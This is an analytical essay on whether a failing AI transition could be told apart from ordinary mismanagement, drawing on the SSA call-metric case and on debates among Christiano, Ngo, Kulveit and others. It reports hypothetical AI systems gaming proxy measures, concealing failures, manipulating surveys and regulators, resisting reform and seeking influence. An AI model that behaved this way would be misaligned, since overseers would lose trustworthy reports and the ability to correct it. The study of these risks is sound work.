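# Whether people can tell, while it is happening, if an AI-driven transition is going well or badly

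## What it would mean to recognise how the transition is going

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over a large share of the work that people now do and the decisions they now make. It may last years or decades. Companies and governments have already begun to hand over tasks, and they judge the results largely by figures they collect themselves. Whether the transition will go wrong is a separate question from whether people living through it could tell early enough to do something about it. Early harm from a faulty AI system may look like ordinary bad management, and by the time people can tell the difference, it may be very hard to remedy.

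### A telephone line with improving figures

In August 2024 the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, moved its national telephone line to a new platform with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. The agency's main measure of waiting, the "average speed of answer", fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes that September. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* that by October 2026 the agency was claiming a yearly average of 5.6 minutes, with automation handling 40 percent of calls.

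In June 2025 the staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the agency's leadership, made just over 50 test calls. Her office reported that more than half never reached a human being and that the rest took 102 minutes on average. That is a small sample from a partisan source. But the audit she then requested, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), explains much of the gap between her office's figure and the agency's. Callers who face a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback, and when the agency calculates its average, it counts everyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

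Counting callback waits as zero makes a large difference to the Social Security Administration's average wait time. In fiscal 2025, 9.3 million callers stayed on the line until an employee answered, and 23.8 million received a callback. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives their average waits as 59 minutes and 1 hour 51 minutes. The combined average is about 96 minutes if callback waits are counted in full and about 17 if they are counted as zero, which is close to the 15.9 that the agency reported for the year. Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than staying on the line, so the 96-minute figure overstates the inconvenience. Another 25 million calls ended without any service, and the agency excludes those callers' waiting time from its averages.

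Good figures alongside unhappy callers have several possible explanations. The service may really have improved, with complaints lagging behind or coming from people with other grievances. Managers may be running it badly. SSA lost thousands of employees in 2025 and moved others from field offices to the phones, and nobody audited the effect on the field offices. Managers may also have chosen a poor target. The average speed of answer is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which is help without a long wait. A proxy can improve without any change in what it stands for.

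The remaining explanation is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also covers conflict with human values. For example, a telephone agent rewarded for calls that end without a transfer to staff might learn to give confident answers that leave callers satisfied but misinformed. Poor targets and misalignment are closely related, because training a system on a proxy can misalign it, but they need different remedies. Managers can replace a bad target quickly, whereas a system that has learned the wrong aim may keep pursuing it after the target changes.

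No source reports anything of this kind at SSA, and a chatbot with 74 answers is unlikely to produce it. But the agency offers its post-call survey only to callers who spoke with an employee, so the survey could not have revealed any such problem. The evidence best supports the view that service did improve, but that the proxy used to measure it made it look better than it was. Less flattering measures also improved. Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 1 hour 40 minutes to 19 minutes, and the wait for a callback fell from 2 hours 32 minutes to 1 hour 2 minutes. The auditors concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved.

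### Noticing, attribution and agreement

Recognising how the transition is going takes three steps. Noticing means seeing that something is wrong. Attribution means finding the cause. Agreement means that enough people accept the finding to act on it. The telephone line example shows that each step can fail even when the other two would be easy.

A problem can be hard to notice even when its cause is a written rule and few people would defend the result as good service. Under one such rule, if Social Security Administration (SSA) employees have not returned a call by the end of the day, the agency cancels the request and does not carry it over. Each caller knows only about their own lost call, and the published average waiting times do not reflect these calls. An audit was needed to count the calls that ended without service, including these.

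People can agree that a change has happened and is good, and still be wrong about its cause. The agency credits its "digital-first" strategy for its gains. But the new platform had been running since August 2024, and the average speed of answer got worse the following winter, when a new benefits law increased calls. It then improved from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when about 1,000 field-office employees a day began answering the phones. The auditors named both the platform and the staff as causes, but did not audit the platform. The timing suggests that the added staff accounted for much of the improvement that month, and a government that credited the software alone would overestimate how many people it can spare.

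The two sides disagreed even though both could read how the agency calculated its average. Warren told Nextgov that the commissioner had lied about wait times. The Social Security Administration (2025) presented the same audit as proof that its metrics were accurate and its service clearly better. The dispute later spread to the auditors. The New Republic, relaying a report in the *Washington Post*, wrote that an earlier draft had contained a "total wait time" of 46 minutes to more than two hours, and that someone had deleted it shortly before publication. Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commissioner told Congress that waits had fallen by 89 percent, from 42 minutes to under 5. By the auditors' figures, 42 minutes was the peak of November 2023, so the commissioner was comparing a very good month with the worst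 one. Outside experts remained split. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* quotes a policy researcher who found the gains hard to believe after such deep staff cuts, and mentions independent observers who thought conditions had improved at least a little.

All three steps can also go wrong in the opposite direction. People can see a decline that is not there, blame an AI system for the effects of a budget cut, or unite behind a mistaken diagnosis. A method that warns of a decline every year is no more useful than one that never does.

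### Welfare now and the ability to steer

"Going well" can refer to people's present welfare: their health, income, safety and the services they receive. It can also refer to their continued ability to change the course of their institutions when they want something different. Much of the disagreement about the transition comes from people using the phrase differently.

A society can become better off while losing its ability to steer. Suppose a country hands its pension office to AI systems over fifteen years. Claims that used to take months take minutes, errors become rare, and satisfaction rises in every survey. At no point does any pensioner become worse off. But the caseworkers retire and nobody replaces them, so their knowledge of how to decide hard cases remains only in a model that no official can interpret. Then parliament votes to treat unpaid carers more generously. Officials cannot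 tell whether the system has made the change as parliament intended, and they cannot switch it off, because nobody is left who could pay ten million pensions without it.

The example does not require a misaligned or power-seeking system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause that loss by itself. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2025 report, likewise distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" versions, in which they do not. Regulators have tended to define loss of control more narrowly, at the level of a single model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns people losing the ability to reliably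 direct, modify or shut down a model. A country could keep that ability for every individual model, at least on paper, and still find the consequences of using it unacceptable.

A society-wide loss of steering is usually called disempowerment, meaning that people lose effective influence over the economy, the state or culture. Disempowerment is relative if they stay prosperous, as the pensioners do, and absolute if they can no longer meet their basic needs.

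People who delegate a decision still have power over it if they can take it back without more disruption than they can bear. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates, for example, can amend the law and resume setting them itself. Steering is harder to observe than welfare because the ability to reverse course shows only when somebody tries to use it, while data on incomes and waiting times come out every month. A society can therefore lose that ability unnoticed during a long run of good years, when nobody has a reason to try.

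### Why the verdict depends on values

How much a loss of steering matters depends partly on values. Someone who cares only about welfare will call the pension office a success, and no further measurement will change his mind. Values also affect smaller decisions. Somebody at SSA had to choose whether two hours at home waiting for a callback count as "waiting".

A society's values may themselves be badly wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that a society can commit grave wrongs without knowing it, and that ours probably does. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of the society share responsibility, and uses slavery as his model case.

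He offers two arguments. The inductive one is that nearly every earlier society had moral blind spots that its members mostly failed to see, and we are in much the same position. Abolishing human sacrifice was real progress for the Romans, but they thought it made them civilised even though they still kept slaves and crucified people.

The disjunctive argument is that small chances of error add up across many judgements. Suppose we are 95 percent confident of each of fifteen independent judgements, for example that our prisons, our treatment of animals and our neglect of the distant poor are not catastrophically wrong. The chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong. This calculation assumes the judgements are independent. If one flaw in our moral outlook lay behind several errors, the judgements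 would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one error would be lower. Williams expects the reverse, because many of the possible errors exclude one another (we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently), which would raise the chance.

Both arguments assume there are moral facts that a whole society can get wrong. A reader who rejects this can still accept the weaker claim that people may later condemn what they do now, by standards they would accept if they were better informed.

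The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has blamed people's failure to see such wrongs on "affected ignorance", a choice not to know what would be easy to know. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that an oppressive practice can also conceal the evidence against it. Aristotle, for example, never worked beside slaves and probably had little to do with them personally. The two explanations call for different remedies, because urging people to look may help if they are avoiding the evidence but does little if the practice hides it from them.

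Williams concludes that a society should try to learn faster about its moral mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them. He recommends savings, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and constitutions that later majorities can amend. Danaher (2019), in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, shares Williams's worry but doubts his proposals. If all moral beliefs are uncertain, the proposals are as risky as anything else. A freer market in moral ideas may spread bad ones, and a society that can reform itself quickly can also follow a moral revolutionary into disaster, which is one reason people write rigid constitutions. But if some moral knowledge is solid, such as the badness of suffering, people should hold on to it, and the resulting programme will be more cautious than Williams's.

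The reply weakens the idea that flexibility is safe, and Williams partly concedes this when he admits that his own measures might one day need reversing. The reply does less to weaken the case for reversibility, because a society that can undo its changes can also undo the bad ones. People who are unsure of their own values therefore have a reason to care about steering the transition even while welfare is rising, because they may later want to correct what they now count as success.

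### Abrupt and gradual failure

A transition could fail suddenly or gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden and conclusive event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also sketched gradual failures, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes human influence eroding without any single breakthrough in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the gradual mechanisms that these two papers propose. Experts also disagree about how likely any loss of control is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026).

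Everyone would notice an abrupt failure once it was under way, but there might be little time left to act. A gradual failure leaves more time, but people may spend most of it unaware of the problem or arguing about its cause.

The correction window is the time during which people can still reverse a harmful process without sacrificing more than they will bear. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, define loss of control as a state in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the difference between those two conditions. The correction window therefore closes at the earlier point, when reversal would take more sacrifice than people will bear, even if it remains possible in principle. Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful process and its correct attribution. Reaching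 agreement and putting things right take further time.

Many people who expect the transition to be manageable put their hopes in warning shots, which are visible, limited AI failures that could persuade people to act before a larger one. People will notice a visible failure, but they also have to agree that it happened and on what caused it. If investigators blame a careless contractor, or if half the public believes the other half made the failure up, the time left to correct course keeps running out.

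## Arguments that failure would look like ordinary mismanagement

A gradual failure would be hardest to recognise if its early stages resembled problems that people already know and tolerate, such as bad targets, corporate lobbying and self-serving officials. Several writers on AI expect this. Some think AI systems will make the usual figures misleading, while others think people could lose their influence even if the figures are accurate. Critics reply that the problems really will be ordinary, or that people will object much sooner than the pessimists assume.

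### Figures that improve while outcomes get worse

The best-known version of the argument is Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The first part describes a slower failure than the AI catastrophe people often picture, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise. Christiano thinks that picture is probably wrong. He assumes that AI is in wide use and that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their makers want.

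Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error suits some goals much better than others. A campaigner who wants to convince a voter called Bob to choose Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work. No quick count of results can show how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because that depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help to create it. The same gap separates reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and raising people's stated satisfaction from helping them live well. Organisations already drift towards what they can measure. He argues that machine learning will widen the gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can, and it needs a measure of which ones succeeded.

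A measure can improve while the problem it is meant to track does not. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 5,000. Preventing one burglary in ten would lower the recorded number to 4,500. Making the report form so tedious that only 40 percent of victims finish it would lower the number to 4,000 without preventing any burglaries. If the city scored its software on recorded burglaries, the software would favour the tedious form, and residents would see only a badly designed website.

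Christiano expects the methods to become uglier as AI systems improve. Police forces would create a false sense of security, hide their failures and pressure people who complain. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who wanted to use their money to change the world would be surrounded by advisers who mislead them into thinking they had.

People would try to repair the proxies, and for a while they would succeed. The city could ask residents about burglaries, reported or not, and score its software on their answers. But the survey would then be the proxy, and capable software might find ways to affect what residents tell the interviewer. Christiano expects repairing the proxies to become too complex for human reasoning. People would then hand that work to AI systems as well, and choose among those systems by trial and error, again using some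 easily measured objective. Many systems would also oppose late attempts at large-scale reform, because the reform would make their targets harder to meet.

For these reasons, he writes, there "may not be any discrete point" at which people generally recognise the failure. Many would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, and they might support badly aimed populist reforms. Educated elites would honestly disagree about whether things were going well, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

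Early failures would also have familiar explanations. According to Christiano, the forces taking control away from people would, in the short term, look much like corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe, as when shareholders rely on managers or voters rely on officials. Chance makes the problem worse, since shareholders who see profits fall cannot easily tell whether the manager was lazy or unlucky. An AI system that pursues a high score at the public's expense is in the agent's position, so its early failures would resemble a manager's. Reasonable people could disagree about whether its purposes were any worse than a corrupt official's.

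The comparison could also mislead people about the remedy. Audits and the threat of dismissal limit what a dishonest manager can get away with, but they would limit an AI system less if the auditors relied on similar systems and nobody could run the organisation without AI.

### Whether independent checks would expose the gap

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Christiano's claims were exceptional and the published evidence for them very thin. By default, he expected AI to improve people's ability to steer society, because new tools usually do more good than harm. Google's search engine, for example, mostly optimises for things that are easy to measure, but it still gives people far better access to information than they had before. Ngo also thought people tend to stop uses of a technology that turn out badly. He considered this less reliable, but added that a slow catastrophe would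 do unprecedented harm and should therefore attract unprecedented support for stopping it.

He also doubted that simple, score-chasing systems could do what Christiano describes. To keep surveys from revealing police failures despite inventive human opposition, a system would have to plan far ahead and account for many things that nobody measures. That requires reasoning about as general as a human's. But people can follow vague instructions because their intelligence is general, and developers should likewise find it easier to train a general system on vague goals. It is therefore unclear why such a system would be stuck with a crude one. If the explanation is that it learned the wrong goal and deceives its makers, the danger is the familiar one of a scheming AI.

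Christiano replied that he had meant systems that understand the world well, not narrow or simple ones. In his scenario, people are the ones who work by trial and error, because they cannot see why a system behaves as it does and so pick whichever one gets the best results. He said he assumed only that measurable goals will become easier to reach than other goals, so that whoever pursues them gains a growing share of resources, and not that competition will be fiercer than it is today. Ngo then withdrew his full endorsement of the criticism because it rested on a reading Christiano had not intended, and said he had become much more sympathetic to the argument.

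They still disagreed about checks. Ngo separates feedback that is practical to use in training from feedback that is not, but that people can still use to judge whether a deployed system is doing a good job. The city cannot run a burglary survey after every decision its software makes, but it can run one a year. Nobody trained the software on the survey, so on Ngo's view the software will not have learned to game it, and the survey should reveal the gap.

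Christiano thinks the two sorts of feedback differ only in degree, and that developers will look for training methods that also produce good results on the more demanding check. In his example, people train systems on human judgements made after one week and check them with judgements made after one year, but they want the judgement people would make after 100 years. Even in this favourable case, he sees a significant chance of systems that pass the one-year check and fail later. Ngo replies that selection by yearly results has only a weak effect because it is so slow.

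The reliability of Ngo's independent check would depend on how many institutions use the same system. A city that renews its contract with the best-scoring supplier each year selects only ten times in a decade, but a developer that sells to a thousand cities could learn from a thousand surveys every year. The check therefore looks most reliable when developers never see the results, or see too few to learn from.

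### Institutions that no longer need people

Better surveys would do little against the failure Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because in their scenario the favourable figures could be true. Their argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people's implicit influence matters more. Firms and states have always needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, which has given them a reason to look after people.

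A government that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI systems did the work, households would lose their wages and the influence that spending them has on what gets produced, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

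The loss of this implicit influence would be hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, growth would be fast, and crime and petty corruption might fall. People could live comfortably on dividends or a basic income. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first phase of automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers who judged the transition by their pay would feel reassured until quite late. Culture might also seem to flourish, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in those cultures now have better tools and a wider audience, but the cultures have little influence within the states around them.

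Anyone who investigated a single decision would find ordinary management, because each decision would have a respectable reason. A firm would replace staff because its competitors had, a ministry would automate to save money, and a company would lobby against a rule that threatened its profits, as companies do now. Each AI system might do exactly what its operators had specified.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on their taxes. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they see and hear. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

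### Whether people would push back

Critics often complain that these scenarios lack a clear causal model. They ask which factors are critical and what steps lead from capable AI to a loss of human control. They say complexity alone is not enough to explain that loss, since AI systems might manage complexity better than people do and might forecast the results of a foolish instruction before anyone acted on it. Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this complaint by naming mechanisms and the direction in which each one pushes, but the outcome depends on how strong those mechanisms are.

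Suppose that every loss of influence leads, through lobbying or dependence, to a further loss k times as large. An initial loss of one unit then grows to 1 + k + k² + …. If k is between zero and one, the further losses shrink toward zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is two units at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. If k is one or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms that give good reasons to think k is above zero. But a small initial loss becomes a catastrophe only if k is close to one or higher, which is a much stronger claim.

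Petr Jedlička's August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in effect argues that k is lower than the pessimists assume. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. Technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters' union fought for rules on AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries will also take different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union's labour protections, for example, may soften the effects of job losses.

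Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and branching paths rather than a smooth slide. He thinks people may react strongly to advanced AI before it exists, and he uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which their reaction becomes powerful enough to redirect AI development.

His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider regulation and redistribution as counterforces and expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. He is more persuasive about differences between countries. If one country keeps its human caseworkers and its neighbour does not, people can compare the two, which is among the better ways to establish a cause. A possible reply from Christiano's essay is that a country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Its citizens might then conclude that caution had been the mistake.

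People may also resist AI without correctly judging whether the transition is going badly. Jedlička remarks that whether AI really caused a round of lay-offs matters less than whom the public blames. Angry people may stop a harmful process by luck, or ban something useful and leave the harmful process running. Christiano predicted poorly directed populist reform, so protests alone would not show whether he or Jedlička was right. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, apparently from nowhere. Until then, people would have little evidence of which account was correct.

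### Many causes at once

Early harm may also look ordinary because it arrives as many separate problems. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive AI takeover with an accumulative path of this kind. Its "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. In Jedlička's summary, these harms slowly converge and weaken society's resilience, until a chain of events brings irreversible collapse. Each problem already has its own specialists. An economist could study the disruption and a security agency the cyberattacks, and both could correctly report that a known problem had become somewhat worse. Neither would be responsible for studying how one problem weakens society's defences against the other.

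Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in an essay of July 2026, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He considers catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries. He guesses that if the transition ends badly, no single one of these will be to blame. He calls the most likely bad outcome a "hot mess", in which many factors combine, and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

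His illustration begins with heavy job losses, which the public blames on AI, "fairly or not". Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The US government panics and withholds new models from the public, so the best systems run only in laboratories and security agencies. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

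People in Barak's example know from the start that something is wrong. They can't identify the cause because there isn't a single one, and their own attempts to fix the problem do some of the damage. Jedlička treats public reaction mainly as something that slows the gradual scenarios, but in Barak's example it helps cause the disaster.

Barak is more hopeful about catching AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. He thinks current models fail in ways that still relate to the task. A model may follow an instruction literally but miss its intent, or break a common-sense rule to finish the job, but it does not generally pretend to do one thing while working on something unrelated. As long as this holds, people can use AI systems to monitor one another, because the monitors will not collude, and more monitoring will catch more failures. He admits that this could change as models become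 more capable, but he expects careful developers to see warning signs. He worries about closed settings such as national security, where failures can go unnoticed because millions of users and independent experts are not looking for them. He also thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that apparent mismanagement would disguise a different kind of failure. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They expect it to worsen inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and possibly to damage democracy. These harms would arise because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI would amplify society's existing weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's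 existence. They see some similarity to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but her account relies more on attackers, whereas they are concerned about "the current path of capitalism".

They also doubt that badly misaligned systems would get far, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. One of their own examples shows that a faulty system can still get through early testing. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which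 revealed the diagnosis in old records but was not available for new patients. The tests did not keep the tool out of hospitals, but people found the failure and its cause because hospitals could establish which patients had sepsis.

Some uses of AI offer no such clear outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can trace harm to a faulty product fairly easily and the maker's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where they call attribution "extremely hard" and the research is still contested. They expect AI to have applications of both kinds. This concession helps the pessimists, because society has had years of experience with social media algorithms and still cannot settle whether they cause only ordinary problems.

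### What would tell the views apart

If a failing transition and a sound one looked exactly alike, good news could not count as evidence for either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the transition is going wrong. If a year of good figures is equally likely in both cases, her estimate should stay at 20 percent. If such a year has a 90 percent chance when things are going well and a 60 percent chance when they are not, her estimate should fall to about 14 percent. The claim that failure would be perfectly disguised therefore cannot be tested in the early stages, and it gives no grounds for treating a fall in reported crime as suspicious.

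The actual arguments are less absolute, and people can check some of their consequences before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence. The table lists some further differences, which are inferences.

| Situation | If ordinary appearances hide a growing failure | If the problems are ordinary |
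|---|---|---|
| Auditors use a measure that played no part in training or choosing the system | Results are worse than the official figures, and the gap grows as systems become more capable | The gap is modest, and repairs close it |
| Elected officials order a change that the system's targets do not favour | The change takes effect more slowly and less fully each time | The change takes effect about as well as it did before automation |
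| People's work and taxes lose importance | Governments pay less attention to them, even while incomes rise | Votes and protest keep their force |
| People organise against a harmful use of AI | They mostly hit the wrong target or change little | They alter how institutions use AI |

Checking systems against a fresh measure is the easiest approach to try. Researchers could train systems on quick ratings and compare the results with slower outcomes withheld from the developers. A wider gap in more capable systems would favour Christiano in his dispute with Ngo, while a gap that stayed the same or shrank would favour Ngo. A measure works only while nobody uses it to select systems, so researchers would have to keep some in reserve.

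Testing whether officials can still change a system's behaviour is more informative than asking whether they could switch it off. No modern city could easily give up electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call that dependence normal. But when a legislature changes the rules for a benefit, auditors can check whether payments follow the new law. If they don't, the cause could still be bad drafting or too few staff. Repeated trials would help identify the cause, especially if offices with more automation did consistently worse than similar offices with less.

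Evidence about people's bargaining power is harder to interpret. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison for governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes, but they differ from other countries in many ways. A democracy that came to live on AI profits would already have elections and courts. Habit or law might keep its government responsive for a long time, and Kulveit and colleagues could then say that the decline had not yet begun.

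Critics of the gradual scenarios hold views that are similarly hard to test against events as they happen. Jedlička allows for a long quiet period followed by sudden conflict, so a quiet period does not count against his view. Narayanan and Kapoor include democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the possible effects of normal technology, so these would not count against their view either.

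Narayanan and Kapoor think that research could reduce some of the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment. They compare the situation to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected a lack of measurements, and further observations settled the question. Research might likewise show whether the assumptions behind the misalignment argument hold for real systems. The comparison fits a slow social failure less well, because people's reactions to what they see change the course of a society, while observing an asteroid does not move it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that evidence will bring the opposing camps to agree on the larger question. Their most testable prediction is that AI will continue to spread slowly through work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and they name the rate of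 adoption as a key figure to watch.

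## When recognition comes too late

Slow adoption of AI would give people longer to collect evidence that a transition is failing and to act on it. How long they need depends on how clear that evidence is. If failure and ordinary mismanagement produce nearly the same signals, even a large number of signals may do little to help people tell them apart.

### Learning from weak signals

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should change someone's mind. They start with the odds of one explanation against another and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The numbers in the following example are invented.

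Suppose an inspector is investigating why an agency's service has got worse since it adopted AI. She puts the odds of misalignment against mismanagement at 1 to 9, which is a 10 percent chance of misalignment. She thinks the probability that complaints rise in a given month is 0.6 if the AI is misaligned and 0.5 if the managers are at fault. One month of rising complaints multiplies the odds by 1.2 and brings the chance of misalignment to about 12 percent. Ten independent signals of this strength multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 10, or about 6.2, and bring the chance to 41 percent. If all ten come from one source, such as ten news stories about the same leaked memo, they count as one signal and she should stay at 12 percent.

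Even a misaligned system would rarely give her ten signals in ten months. She should expect about six. Each month without a rise is slight evidence for mismanagement, because it multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After six rises and four quiet months, the probability of misalignment is 12 percent. At that pace, she would need roughly 110 monthly readings, or nine years, to reach even odds.

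She would learn much faster from a signal that mismanagement seldom produces, even if the signal is not dramatic. If its probability is 0.3 under misalignment and 0.03 under mismanagement, seeing it once raises her estimate of the probability of misalignment from 10 percent to 53 percent. With monthly readings, she would typically reach even odds in about five months.

Complaints, flattering figures and lobbying do little to show which explanation is right, but some events would be hard to blame on bad managers. One would be if the system kept pursuing a faulty target after the agency had replaced it. Another would be if offices under very different managers failed in the same way when they shared a model, while offices with another model did not, though a careless supplier could still be the cause. If the system behaves better under inspection than in daily use, that is weaker evidence than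 it may appear, because human managers also behave better for inspectors.

A capable misaligned system might hide the telling signal. If it lowered the probability of the signal appearing from 0.3 to 0.05, one sighting would raise the inspector's estimate of misalignment only to about 16 percent. People may also disagree about the probabilities, which nobody can measure to within a tenth. Suppose a colleague thinks rising complaints are slightly more likely under mismanagement than under misalignment, at 0.6 against 0.5. After the same ten signals, he should put the chance of misalignment at about 2 percent, while the inspector puts it at 41 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, and more signals of the same kind would widen the gap between their estimates.

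### How much time is left after people notice

People who read the evidence well can still recognize harm too late to correct it. In another hypothetical example, AI systems run 5 percent of a country's key functions, such as benefits, electricity and hospital scheduling, and that share doubles every D years. Harm becomes noticeable when the share reaches 20 percent, and people can no longer correct it once the share reaches 50 percent.

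If a share doubles every D years, it grows from 5 to 20 percent, the level at which people notice, in 2D years. It reaches the limit of 50 percent after about 3.3D years, which leaves people about 1.3D years to respond. If collecting data, reaching agreement and acting take 2.5 years in all, they succeed only if D is more than about 1.9 years.

With D at three years, people notice in year 6 and finish the correction in the middle of year 9, well before the limit at the end of year 10. With D at a year and a half, they notice three years sooner, in year 3, but don't finish until the middle of year 6, after the limit at the end of year 5. Starting with a share of 1 percent would not help the faster country, because every date would come later but the time between noticing and the limit would be the same.

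Noticing the harm earlier makes a large difference. If people could see it at 10 percent, they would have 2.3D years left, and correction would succeed as long as D was above about 1.1 years. Cutting the response time from 2.5 years to 1.5 would help nearly as much. A response that relied on the inspector's nine years of complaint data would be quick enough only if D were about seven years or more.

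Constant doubling is a pessimistic assumption, because a share cannot keep doubling as it approaches 100 percent. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. If the ratio of AI-run to human-run functions doubles every D years, instead of the AI-run share, people have 2D years after noticing, and D needs to exceed only 1.25. The 50 percent limit is harder to defend than the growth curve. Nobody knows of a share at which correction becomes impossible, and the limit for any institution depends on what it has lost during the transition.

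### How the options disappear

The simplest loss when people recognise a problem late is the ability to stop for repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that developers find it hard to fix a general-purpose model after deployment, because the fix disrupts the operations that rely on it. A hospital can switch off a scheduling tool that it tried last month, but once it has reorganised its wards around the tool, switching it off means cancelling surgery.

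Skills disappear more slowly. If the imagined pension office lost a tenth of its remaining caseworkers each year, fewer than half would be left after seven years. New caseworkers learn from experienced ones, so rebuilding takes longer the later it begins. The response time in the timing example would grow while people were still collecting evidence.

Competition discourages people from stopping even when they still could. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments face a similar choice if they think other countries will not adopt comparable safety measures. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) also describes how rivals who all come to see one technology as the future compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives, so anyone who later wants an alternative may find that nobody has developed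 one.

Christiano describes a more troubling mechanism in Part II of *What failure looks like*. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. He does not know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

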